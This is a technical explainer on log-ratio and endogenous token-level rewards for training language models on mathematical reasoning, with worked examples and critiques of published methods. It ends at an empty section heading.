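# Token-level reasoning rewards from the log-probability ratio of two language models

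## Scoring each token with two language models

A log-ratio reward is a score for one token of text, such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Two language models, the scoring model and the reference model, each assign the token a probability. The score is the logarithm of the scoring model's probability minus the logarithm of the reference model's. Researchers have proposed using these scores to train language models that work through problems in writing, especially in mathematics, because every token of a solution gets a score and nobody has to mark the individual steps.

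Whether the scores are suitable as reasoning rewards depends on what raises a token's probability under the scoring model. The probability can rise because the reasoning is sound or because the text resembles the training data, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

### How a language model assigns probabilities

At each position in a text, a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens that came before. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of model training, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these next-token probabilities. Logarithms turn products into sums, so:

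log P(text) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + log P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

All numbers below use natural logarithms, so a token of probability 0.5 contributes −0.69 to the sum and a token of probability 0.01 contributes −4.61. No probability exceeds 1, so no term is positive, and each further token either lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. Because each token contributes its own term, any score that is a log-probability of the whole text already splits into scores for its tokens.

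Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters to raise the log-probability of each next token. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues with the same objective on a much smaller set of demonstrations, which are prompts paired with responses for the model to imitate. Lambert notes that, unlike in pretraining, developers leave the prompt tokens out of the objective, so that the model learns to produce responses and not user questions, and that they change the parameters in steps ten to a hundred times smaller.

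In an exercise in Lambert's book, the reader fine-tunes a pretrained model with one billion parameters on No Robots, a set of instructions and responses that people wrote by hand. At the start the model rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred steps it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops. Very little of that improvement can be new knowledge. Lambert describes SFT as the stage that teaches format and lays the basis for following instructions. This matters for any reward built on a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning changes the probabilities of tokens used for layout and phrasing as well as those used in calculations.

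### Reinforcement learning on text

In SFT the model learns from texts that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning it generates its own, and training makes the better ones more probable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) applies the usual reinforcement learning terms to the text "The color of the sky", which is the state. The model picks "is" as its action, the new state is the old text with "is" added to the end, and the next action is "blue". The policy, the rule that assigns probabilities to actions, is the language model itself. Sun and van der Schaar stress that text comes with no reward. Unlike in a board game, where the rules define winning, somebody has to construct one.

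Given a reward for each token, the return from a token is the sum of its own reward and all the rewards after it. (Work on language models usually leaves out the discount that reinforcement learning elsewhere applies to later rewards.) Training then follows the policy gradient. For each token that the model generated, the procedure computes the direction in parameter space that would make the token more probable, multiplies it by a number that measures how well things went, and takes a small step:

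change in parameters ∝ (measure of success) × gradient of log P(token | text so far)

A positive number makes the token more likely, and a negative number makes it less likely. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this family, uses the return as the number, usually after subtracting a baseline to reduce noise. One common baseline is the average reward of the other solutions to the same problem. Suppose the model writes four solutions. One is right and earns 1, and the other three are wrong and earn 0. The right solution has a baseline of 0, so each of its tokens gets +1. Each wrong solution has a baseline of one third, so each of its tokens gets −1/3.

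If the only reward arrives at the end of a solution, the return is the same from every position, and the update pushes every token equally hard in the same direction. In a successful solution, the update encourages a false start as much as the later step that repaired it, and in a failed one, it discourages twenty correct lines as much as the mistake that caused the failure. Working out which parts of a solution caused its success or failure is the problem of credit assignment.

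A single reward for a whole solution gives less information about each token as the solution gets longer, and very little when the solution runs to tens of thousands of tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives the length of a solution as about 500 tokens for a grade-school math problem and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for a hard competition problem. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained largely on whether its final answers were right, averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

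A reward for the final answer does carry some information about individual steps. A step that tends to lead to failure will appear more often in failed solutions than in successful ones, so its probability falls over enough samples. Zhang calls the uniform update a crude approximation that still works for shorter solutions. Rewards for correct answers were also central to the large reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, although Lambert notes that this stage came after supervised fine-tuning on more than 100,000 reasoning samples. A denser reward therefore has to improve on a method that already works, either by needing fewer samples or by getting better results.

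Token-level rewards would make the return vary with position. If token 40 of a solution is a mistake and has a strongly negative reward, the returns from tokens 1 to 40 all fall, and the returns from token 41 onwards do not change. Correct work before the mistake is therefore penalized along with it, but correct work after it is not.

### Outcome rewards, process rewards and the cost of step labels

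An outcome reward is one score for a whole solution, usually based on whether its final answer is right. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) writes it as a reward that is zero at every token except the last. When the correct answer is known, a program can compute this reward by comparing that answer with the solution's final answer as strings. Developers can also train an outcome reward model to predict the result. Such a model may output a number at every token, but Lambert points out that its training gives each token the label of the whole solution, so the labels don't mark errors in the reasoning.

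That omission matters because language models sometimes reach right answers by wrong reasoning. A process reward model (PRM) scores the steps instead. In the standard design, annotators mark each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the model learns to predict that mark at the end of the step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses only the position of the first wrong step as the label, on the grounds that the correctness of later steps is ambiguous after an error. Annotators must still check the mathematics line by line until they find an error.

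Steps can be labelled automatically instead of by human readers. In Math-Shepherd, a model writes several continuations from each intermediate step, and the step's label is the share of them that reach the right answer. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that, with ten steps per solution and eight continuations per step, each problem requires 80 extra solutions, and collecting the labels takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model.

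The labels are also noisy. If one success among the eight continuations is enough to mark a step as good, a faulty step passes whenever the model recovers from it. If the label is the fraction of successes, a sound step in a hard problem gets a low score because the model makes unrelated mistakes later.

### The log-ratio reward

The log-ratio reward gives every token a score without either kind of step label. Its definition is:

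reward(token) = β × [log P(token | text so far) under the scoring model − log P(token | text so far) under the reference model]

The positive constant β sets the scale of the reward, and many uses omit it. Because log-probabilities add up over a text, the token rewards of a solution sum to β times the log-ratio for the whole solution. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes the whole-text version as an implicit reward model, since the reward comes from probabilities a language model already produces. The reference there is normally the model from which the scoring model's training started.

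For example, the problem could be "A box holds 12 eggs. How many eggs do 5 boxes hold?" and the solution "12 × 5 = 60". The probabilities below are invented, each symbol counts as one token, and β is 1.

| Token | Probability, scoring model | Probability, reference model | Ratio | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| × | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.60 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 0.18 |
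| = | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 60 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| Whole line | 0.411 | 0.071 | 5.76 | 1.75 |

The five rewards add up to 1.75, which is the logarithm of 5.76, the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the whole line. The equals sign scores zero because both models give it a probability of 0.99 after "12 × 5". A token to which both models gave a probability of 0.02 would also score zero, although its log-probability is −3.91. The reward depends only on the ratio between the two models' probabilities, regardless of how high or low both are.

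If the line instead ends in "65", with a probability of 0.01 under the scoring model and 0.08 under the reference, that token scores −2.08 and the line's total drops to −1.02. The penalty falls on the wrong number and the four tokens before it keep their scores, as one would want from a reward for reasoning.

In the first row of the table, the token "12" earns 0.41 for coming first, although "5 × 12 = 60" is an equally good solution. The invented scoring model has a bias toward one order, perhaps because its training texts usually put the quantity per box before the number of boxes. The last column does not distinguish the effect of this bias from the credit for a correct product.

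Zhang's survey defines the credit of a token as the difference in expected final reward between generating onwards from that token and generating onwards from an alternative at the same point, with everything else kept the same. The survey treats scores from the ratio of two policies as proxies until someone has checked them against such comparisons. Under this definition, "12" would get almost no credit relative to "5", while "60" would get a great deal relative to "65".

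A log-ratio reward can be confused with the log-ratio penalty used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has the opposite sign. In that setting, developers commonly subtract β times the log of the ratio between the probabilities from the model in training and from its starting point, to keep the model from drifting. With a log-ratio reward, the model is trained toward tokens with a high ratio, and the two models being compared are usually fixed in advance, or at least separate from the model in training.

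### Inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour

The case for treating such a ratio as a reward comes largely from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL looks for a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for good behaviour. Driving is a standard example, because recording a good driver is far easier than writing a formula for good driving. Sun and van der Schaar distinguish IRL from imitation learning, which copies the expert directly without inferring a reward. They class SFT as behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. They also warn that different assumptions produce different rewards from the same behaviour.

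In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) dispute the narrow reading of SFT. They prove that, for text generation without discounting, the SFT objective is a special case of an established IRL method. A fine-tuned model therefore contains a token-level reward that explains the demonstrations it was trained on. If the experts who wrote them reasoned well and also liked to open by restating the question, the reward has to account for both.

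### Where the scoring model comes from

Published methods obtain their scoring models from quite different evidence, and this limits what a high score can mean.

Some methods use only demonstrations, with no solutions marked as wrong. Dense-Path REINFORCE, the method of Li and colleagues, uses the finished SFT model as its scoring model and a checkpoint saved halfway through the same fine-tuning as its reference. A token scores well if the second half of the fine-tuning made it more probable, so how well the score reflects correctness depends on the quality of the demonstrations.

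Others use a single model, pretrained or fine-tuned, with no reference model. One example is the endogenous reward, which is computed from the model's logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Pan and colleagues report that it can be written in a form equivalent to the token's log-probability, so strictly speaking it is not a ratio. Because no second model's log-probability is subtracted, a token that would be improbable under any model keeps its low score. Like the log-ratio, the endogenous reward gets its information from next-token prediction on existing text.

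The remaining methods learn from solutions labelled right or wrong. Yuan and colleagues had a model write eight solutions to each of about 33,000 mathematics problems, checked the final answers, and trained the scoring model so that the log-ratio of a whole solution predicts whether its answer is right. They then used the same ratio to score individual steps, and call the result an implicit process reward model (PRM). PRIME, a reinforcement learning method, also starts from outcome labels and updates the scoring model while the policy trains. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the cost of annotating steps as the reason for this design.

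The implicit PRM and PRIME learn from both correct and incorrect solutions, using an answer key or some other judge of the final answer to label them. Their formula looks the same as that of Dense-Path REINFORCE, but their scoring model has been trained on these labels. A good result for either method is therefore weak evidence about a ratio whose scoring model has learned only from demonstrations.

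## What a token's score contains: progress towards a right answer, and the writer's habits

Very different scoring models can share the same formula. Probability theory singles out one that would make the log-ratio a fair measure of a token's contribution. No one has this model in practice, but it is a useful standard for judging real scoring models.

### The ideal scoring model

If the reference model wrote a very large number of solutions to one problem, a model that reproduced the token frequencies of only the solutions with right answers would be the reference model conditioned on ending with a right answer. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls this the success-conditioned policy.

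Let "right" stand for the event that the reference model, writing on from a given point, reaches the right answer. Bayes' rule gives:

P(token | text so far, right) = P(token | text so far) × P(right | text with the token) / P(right | text before it)

Dividing by P(token | text so far) and taking logarithms gives:

log P(token | text so far, right) − log P(token | text so far) = log P(right | text with the token) − log P(right | text before it)

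The left side is a log-ratio reward with β = 1 and the conditioned reference as the scoring model. The right side is how much the token changes the log-probability of success. A token scores above zero if it makes a right answer more likely, below zero if less likely, and zero if it makes no difference.

The idea is older than its use on language models. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) compares an action's probability given what happened later with its probability under the policy. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the logarithmic form of this comparison.

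Suppose the reference model can begin a problem with approach A or approach B and picks each half of the time. It succeeds in 80% of attempts with A and 20% of attempts with B. Out of 100 attempts, 40 succeed through A and 10 through B, so the overall success rate is 50% and A accounts for 80% of the successes. The token that commits the solution to A scores ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, and the token that commits it to B scores ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. The scores differ by ln 4 = 1.39 because A succeeds four times as often as B. Zhang's survey defines credit by a similar comparison with an alternative token, but it uses the difference between success rates instead of their ratio.

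The later tokens get credit in the same way. After A, the chance of success is 0.8, and by the end of a right solution it is 1, so the remaining tokens together score ln(1/0.8) = 0.22. After B, they score ln(1/0.2) = 1.61. Both solutions total 0.69, which is ln 2. In general, every right solution to a problem has the same total, the negative logarithm of the reference model's success rate on it. A wrong solution totals minus infinity, because its chance of success falls to zero somewhere. (Real models never assign a probability of exactly zero, so real penalties are finite.)

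The scores also have an upper limit. The chance of success can't rise above 1, so no token can score more than the negative logarithm of the chance of success just before it. If the reference model would succeed from some point half of the time, the next token can score at most 0.69.

Even for this ideal score, only the sign is reliable. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Teacher?*, point out that raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 and raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 both score ln 2, although the first adds 10 percentage points and the second adds 40. Recovering the gain in percentage points requires knowing the chance of success before the step, which the log-ratio doesn't contain.

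A related version uses only failed solutions in the denominator, instead of everything the reference model writes. *OPPO* (2026) derives credit this way. In the example, A appears in 80% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones, so it scores ln 4 = 1.39, which is the change in the log-odds of success. The two versions nearly agree when success is rare, because almost everything the model writes is then a failed solution. *AgentOPSD* (2026), a method for training agents, relies on this to use the ordinary reference in place of the failures.

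### When someone else wrote the demonstrations

A scoring model usually learns from texts that the reference model did not write. To see what this does to the score, add and subtract the log-probability under the conditioned reference:

log-ratio reward = [log P(conditioned reference) − log P(reference)] + [log P(scoring model) − log P(conditioned reference)]

The first bracket, the progress term, is the change in the log-chance of success. The second, called the habit term here, measures how the scoring model's text differs from the reference model's own correct solutions in wording, layout, length, preferred method and anything else. Because the conditioned reference cancels out, the equation is exact for any scoring model. However, only the sum of the two terms is observable.

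Suppose a demonstrator opens 90% of solutions with "First," and the reference model opens 10% of its solutions that way. The word has no effect on success, so 10% of the reference model's correct solutions also open with it, and the progress term is zero. A scoring model that has learned the demonstrator's habit still gives the word a score of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. If the scoring model has scaled down all other openings in proportion, each of them scores −2.2. If the 2.2 were progress, the word would multiply the chance of success by nine, which is impossible for any problem that the reference model already solves more than one time in nine.

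The habit term can also give a score the opposite sign to its progress term. Suppose the demonstrator uses approach B 90% of the time. B now scores ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, made up of −0.92 for progress and 1.50 for habit, and A scores −1.61. A model trained on these rewards learns to choose B more often, even though it fails with B four times out of five. This could still help the model if the demonstrator can finish B every time and the model also learns the later steps. But the score for choosing B doesn't show whether the model will learn them.

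Li, Cao and colleagues study self-distillation, where the scoring model is the same language model with a hint added to its prompt, such as a reference solution. They split what this report calls the habit term into two parts. The first is error of judgement, meaning that the model with the hint still does not behave like a model that is going to succeed. The second is preference, the variation that comes from how the hint is worded or formatted. The score has the wrong sign when the sum of these two parts is opposite in sign to the progress term and larger in size. Where a step makes no difference to success, that sum is the entire reward.

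The log-ratio of two models is the standard statistical measure of how strongly a token suggests that one of them wrote the text and not the other, which is why the writer's habits affect it so much. The token "First,", for example, is excellent evidence of authorship. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) similarly distinguishes how informative a token is about the feedback a teacher has seen from how informative it is about the outcome. Evidence of authorship is sometimes useful. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, use the ratio between a model tuned on high-quality writing and its own base model because it favours tokens characteristic of that writing. This suits essays, because style matters much more to the quality of an essay than to that of a proof.

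### Near and distant demonstrators

The habit term vanishes if the scoring model is the reference model conditioned on success. Developers can approximate that model by sampling solutions from the reference model, keeping those with right answers, and fine-tuning a copy on them. Russo notes this approximation and proves that exact conditioning cannot lower the success rate, though it may barely raise it. If two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the model picks each equally often, one round of conditioning moves the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. The log-ratios are also tiny, about 0.01 in either direction, as they should be when the choice hardly matters.

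Texts from a different model move the score the other way. The best evidence comes from on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes solutions and a teacher model scores every token by the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. *Lightning OPD 2.0* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) started with a small model that had learned from the demonstrations of one teacher, Qwen3-8B, and then used a stronger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, to score its solutions. This raised average accuracy on three mathematics competitions only from 48.3% to 48.6%.

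Wu and colleagues suspected differences in wording and cadence that recur from one solution to the next. They estimated the recurring part of the log-ratio from solutions to other problems, using each token's identity, its position in the solution and how unlikely it was under the student model. After they subtracted this estimate, the same teacher brought the student to 51.7%. With a stronger student, the subtraction raised the result by only one point, from 73.6% to 74.6%. The subtraction is imprecise because some recurring tokens may be useful and some habits appear only in particular contexts, which they acknowledge by calling the recurring part a proxy.

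*RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared two teachers for the same untuned student. One was a heavily trained instruction-following model. The other had received only light reinforcement learning in mathematics and wrote more like the student. The instruction-following model was slightly better at competition problems, averaging 34.9% against 32.5%. But its student reached 15.7%, while the other teacher's student reached 20.7%. The largest gaps between the student and the instruction-following teacher were on tokens such as "The", "If", "Thus" and paragraph breaks. With the other teacher, they were mostly on digits, operators and words like "subsets". The comparison covers only one pair of teachers and one student, but the token lists make it more convincing than the accuracies alone that the difference in style made the instruction-following model a worse teacher.

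Even a model that scores its own text can have different writing habits once it has read a hint. When Pan, Tao and colleagues put a verified solution in the prompt, the average size of the log-ratio was 0.263 on style tokens and 0.083 on tokens of mathematical content. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) also found larger weights at style-related positions, including places where the student expressed the same mathematical idea in other words. These figures don't directly measure the progress and habit terms, because Pan, Tao and colleagues sorted tokens by vocabulary and counted "Wait" as style, even though a "Wait" that begins a successful correction makes progress towards the right answer.

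The effect appeared in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), where students whose teacher had seen extra information during training referred to "the given solution" in tests that gave them only the question.

A partial remedy is to make the writer's habits affect the numerator and the denominator equally. Pan, Tao and colleagues scored each token once with a correct solution in the prompt and once with an incorrect one in the same layout, and took the difference. This raised a four-billion-parameter model's average accuracy in mathematics to 78.4%, from 74.8% with the correct solution alone. Li, Cao and colleagues object that the habits cancel only if both prompts shift the model's style in the same way, which an identical layout does not guarantee.

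Students don't pick up every habit of their teacher. In experiments with a teacher that reasons in Spanish, *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found that students picked up the language in most set-ups, but not when they learned from their own samples under reverse KL, the objective that corresponds to using the log-ratio as a reward. A student that never writes Spanish is never rewarded for it, but a student that already writes "First," one time in ten will be rewarded for it regularly.

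### How a total conceals its parts

Best-of-N selection scores each solution with a single number, and summing the token scores makes the two terms harder to separate. Suppose the scoring model behaves like the conditioned reference in the A/B example, except that it gives "First," a higher probability. A wrong final number lowers the solution's score by 2.08, as "65" did in the multiplication example.

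| Solution | Opening | Approach | Rest of the solution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with "First,", uses B, ends wrong | 2.20 | −0.92 | −2.08 | −0.80 |
| Opens otherwise, uses A, ends right | −2.20 | 0.47 | 0.22 | −1.51 |

The wrong solution wins, although it has the worse approach and the wrong answer. Without the opening, the totals would be −3.00 and 0.69.

In long solutions, even weak habits can outweigh progress. For a given problem, the progress terms of a right solution add up to the same total however long the solution is. That total is 0.69 if the reference model solves the problem half of the time, and 4.6 if it solves it once in a hundred attempts. Habit terms can accumulate with every token. An average of only 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens, and many reasoning models write far longer solutions.

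Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value*, gave the scoring copy of a model a helpful explanation of each solution and compared its probabilities with those of the model that wrote the solution. The mean log-ratio per token was −0.033 for right solutions and −0.050 for wrong ones. The progress terms of a right solution never add up to less than zero, so its negative total must come from the habit term. At these averages, a right solution of 10,000 tokens would total about −330 and a wrong one of 5,000 tokens about −250, so a selector that compared totals would choose the wrong solution because it is shorter.

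Dividing by length removes that distortion, but the mean still depends heavily on a few tokens. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, about 3% of tokens accounted for 52% of the total magnitude of the log-ratios. This concentration is useful if those tokens are decisive steps, but if they are turns of phrase, the rest of the solution has little effect on the mean.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the average score separates right solutions from wrong ones. They scored each token by the difference between its log-probabilities given a helpful explanation and a misleading one, which resembles the version with failed solutions in the denominator. That version ranks tokens by their chance of success only if the two sets of probabilities are those of succeeding and failing solutions, and free-text explanations need not produce such probabilities. On the 2025 AIME, a right solution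 outscored a wrong one 50.5% of the time, about chance. A separate language model given the same information picked the better solution about 94% of the time, so the token probabilities failed to reflect information that was available. On biology questions, with a different model and only the correct answer as the hint, right solutions outscored wrong ones between 81% and 92% of the time. The model, subject and hint all changed, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered, but the different results show that the balance between the two terms has to be measured for each use.

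### Right answers and sound reasoning

Without the habit term, the score would still reward reaching the right answer rather than taking valid steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* notes that researchers use "process reward model" (PRM) both for a model that estimates the chance of eventually getting the right answer and for a model that judges whether a step is correct. Yuan and colleagues' implicit PRM is of the first kind, and defines a step's reward as the change in the expected outcome. ProcessBench tests the second ability, by having models find the first wrong step.

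The score can be low for valid reasoning and high for invalid reasoning. Approach B may be valid and still score −0.92, because the reference model usually fails to complete it. *SCAN* (2025) points out that step labels from sampled continuations have the same weakness.

Conversely, an invalid step loses no score if the solution still reaches the right answer. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of simplifying 16/64 by cancelling the two sixes, which yields the correct 1/4. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) has a problem about a reader who was on page 60 an hour ago and is now on page 90 of 210. The model's solution computes the hourly progress as 60 − 90 = −30 pages, then divides the remaining 120 pages by 30 and correctly answers four hours. If the model nearly always drops the minus sign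 at that point, the false line scores about zero. Every right solution to a problem has the same total under the ideal score, so the total can't be higher for a sound derivation than for a lucky one.

A worse case is what Mang and colleagues call a miracle step, where a solution wanders and then produces the correct value with no derivation. If the chance of success was 0.2 before the value appeared and is close to 1 afterwards, the step scores about 1.6, more than any other step is likely to get. They suspect that memorized answers are partly responsible. When they made the model answer without any reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most probable responses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, against 63% of the problems where other kinds of unsound reasoning had led to a correct answer.

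How often a right answer rests on faulty reasoning depends on the model. Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems on which a small model's right answers had all rested on faulty reasoning, and gave them to the leading models of 2025. On this set, chosen to provoke the fault, the reasoning was faulty in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that the gap between how often models answer correctly and how often they reason correctly shrinks for the largest and best models. The gap was wide for Mang and colleagues' small model, which had four billion parameters and had trained on outcome rewards. With 1,024 attempts at each problem of the 2024 AIME, its success rate was 31.2 percentage points lower when they required sound reasoning as well as the right answer.

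## Reading a reward from one model's logits

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose a reward that needs only one language model, instead of the two that a log-ratio reward needs. They argue that any model trained to predict the next token, whether only pretrained or also fine-tuned, already contains a reward for each token, which a short formula can recover from the logits. They call this the endogenous reward, and they call a language model used as a reward model in this way EndoRM. If the argument holds, developers could stop collecting preference data and training a separate reward model.

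The formula comes from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), with the writers of the training text as the experts.

### One function for the policy and the reward

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning pays a policy a bonus for keeping its choices random, on top of the ordinary reward. A constant α, the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. The soft Q-function, Q(text, token), is the total that a policy can expect if it writes this token and then continues as well as possible, with future bonuses included. The soft value, V(text), is the expected total before the policy has chosen the token:

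V(text) = α × log [sum over all tokens of exp(Q(text, token) / α)]

The policy that earns the highest total is the soft-optimal policy, and its probabilities satisfy:

α × log P(token | text) = Q(text, token) − V(text)

In text generation the next state is certain, because it is the old text with the token added. Without discounting, a token's Q is therefore its own reward plus the value of the longer text. Computing Q from a reward is hard, since the value depends on everything that might follow. Going back from Q to the reward takes one subtraction:

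reward(token) = Q(text, token) − V(text with the token)

*IQ-Learn* (Garg et al., 2021) calls this step the inverse soft Bellman operator and uses it to simplify IRL. The usual formulation searches for a reward under which the expert beats every other policy, which requires finding the best policy for each candidate reward. Training this way is often unstable. Because Q determines both the policy and the reward, *IQ-Learn* searches over Q alone.

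When only recorded expert behaviour is available, IQ-Learn minimizes the average of V − Q over the expert's actions plus a penalty proportional to the average squared reward. It works well in simulated control. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones.

### From next-token training to a token reward

Li, Xu and colleagues use the same change of variables for text but leave out the penalty. Their objective is the total reward of the demonstrations minus the value of the prompt. For a demonstration of H tokens, substituting the formula for the reward gives:

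sum of [Q(token) − V(text after the token)] − V(prompt) = sum of [Q(token) − V(text before the token)]

The two sides are equal because the value after one token is the value before the next, and the value after the last token is zero. If the policy is the softmax of Q, each term on the right is α times the log-probability of a demonstrated token, so the Q that solves this IRL problem also makes the demonstrations most probable. Next-token training maximizes this same probability, so a model at its training optimum has logits that solve the IRL problem.

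This equivalence is sound. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a more general version, which holds for any finite set of demonstrations as long as each action has only one possible outcome.

Putting logits in the place of Q gives the endogenous reward:

reward(token) = logit of the token − V(text with the token) = α × log P(token | text) + V(text) − V(text with the token)

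The values V come from the logits at the current and the next position. Without discounting, they cancel over a whole response except at the start, so the total is α × log P(response | prompt) + V(prompt). Since V(prompt) is the same for every response to a prompt, choosing the response with the highest endogenous reward means choosing the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, and the IRL derivation adds nothing to that choice.

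### The values that training leaves free

Adding the same number to every logit at one position doesn't change the probabilities there, because the softmax cancels it. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it can't determine this number. But the number changes the value V at that position, and therefore the rewards of the tokens on either side.

Suppose α is 1 and a model has written "12 × 5 =". Only two tokens can come next, "60" with a logit of 4 and "65" with a logit of 1. After either one, the text ends with a full stop or a line break, each with a logit of 2. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding 4 to both logits at the position after "60".

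| Token | Probability | Reward | Reward after the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 1.31 | −2.69 |
| 65 | 0.05 | −1.69 | −1.69 |
| Closing token after "60" | 0.50 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Closing token after "65" | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Whole response with "60" | 0.48 | 3.31 | 3.31 |
| Whole response with "65" | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The wrong number now scores higher than the right one, although the two versions of the model would generate identical text. The totals stay the same because the closing token's score rises by as much as the score of "60" falls.

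Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and any choice of state values, exactly one reward makes the policy soft-optimal with those values. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of n × k numbers, but the policy puts only n × (k − 1) independent constraints on them because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves one number per state free. Two rewards that fit the same policy differ by a reward shaping term, meaning a difference of state values. Li, Vu and colleagues derive their reward from the same kind of IRL problem and also describe it as unique only up to shaping.

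For text, this count understates the freedom. Every token leads to a state that no other token leads to, so a suitable choice of values can give each token before the last any reward. One choice gives zero reward to every token except the last, which receives the log-probability of the whole response plus a constant. That is an outcome reward, and it explains the demonstrations as well as the endogenous reward does. IRL therefore can't identify which token deserves the credit without a further assumption.

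The penalty in IQ-Learn is such an assumption. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) applies IQ-Learn to language models. Its objective is the next-token loss used to train nearly all language models, plus λ times the square of the recovered reward. The squared term ties each log-probability to a difference of values, and setting λ = 0 removes this term.

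They also added up each version's rewards over responses that the models had written and compared the totals with measures of quality. When they trained with the penalty and some of the model's own samples, the rank correlations were between 0.41 and 0.65 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for grade-school mathematics. With ordinary next-token training, the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04 on every task. Part of the gap may come from the method, since they calculated the correlations over whole validation sets, and the constant V(prompt) does not cancel between different prompts. The models were also small by current standards. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to read a reward from an ordinary model's logits.

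Free values do little harm in some forms of training. If REINFORCE multiplies each token's gradient by the undiscounted sum of rewards from that token onwards, all the values in the sum cancel except the value of the text before the token. That value is the same for every token the model could have chosen there, so it acts as a baseline, which affects the noise of the updates but not their average direction. Free values cause problems when someone reads a single token's score as a judgement of that token, or weights tokens unequally, because the values then no longer cancel.

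### What the theorems assume about the experts

Li, Xu and colleagues prove two results about their reward, both assuming that the experts are soft-optimal for some true reward. This means that experts write a response with probability proportional to exp(true reward / α). The true reward of a response is then α times the logarithm of that probability, plus a constant for the prompt. If experts write one response to a prompt twice as often as another, its true reward is 0.69α higher.

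So the theorems assume that common text is good text. This might be a tolerable approximation for a model fine-tuned on carefully checked solutions. But for a pretrained model, the "experts" are everyone whose text was in the training data, and the assumption implies that a popular misconception has a higher true reward than a correction that few people wrote.

The theorem on preferences bounds the error in using the endogenous reward to predict which of two responses a person will prefer. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference between the two total rewards. Let ε be the largest gap, over all texts and tokens, between the model's log-probability and the experts'. For responses of H tokens, the predicted chance is wrong by at most αHε/2, because the logistic function's slope is at most 1/4 and each total reward can be off by up to αHε.

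A probability can't be wrong by more than 1, so with α = 1 the bound is informative only if Hε is below 2. For a 500-token solution, that requires ε below 0.004, so the model's probability for every token in every context, however rare, would have to be within about 0.4% of the experts'.

The other theorem concerns compounding errors in imitation. When a model writes a token that experts would not have written, the text it continues from is unlike its training examples, which makes further mistakes more likely. For true rewards between 0 and 1 per token, Li, Xu and colleagues prove that the original model falls short of the experts by at most a constant multiple of H²ε. For a policy that reinforcement learning has fully optimized for the endogenous reward, the bound is a constant multiple of Hε. Doubling the response length quadruples the bound for the original model but only doubles it for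 the trained one.

These are upper limits on two errors, so they don't establish that the trained policy is better. The quadratic limit may also be too pessimistic. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour summarize 2024 work by Foster and colleagues showing that, under suitable conditions, the squared distance between the expert's and the imitator's distributions over whole trajectories shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This gives tight limits on the lost reward without adding up errors step by step.

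The comparison also depends on whether the reward includes the entropy bonus. If it does, as for the experts in the theorem, a policy's shortfall is exactly α times the average log-ratio of its own probability to the experts' probability, taken over the responses it writes. For the original model this average is at most Hε, so its shortfall grows at most linearly with length even before any reinforcement learning.

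### The policy that this reward favours

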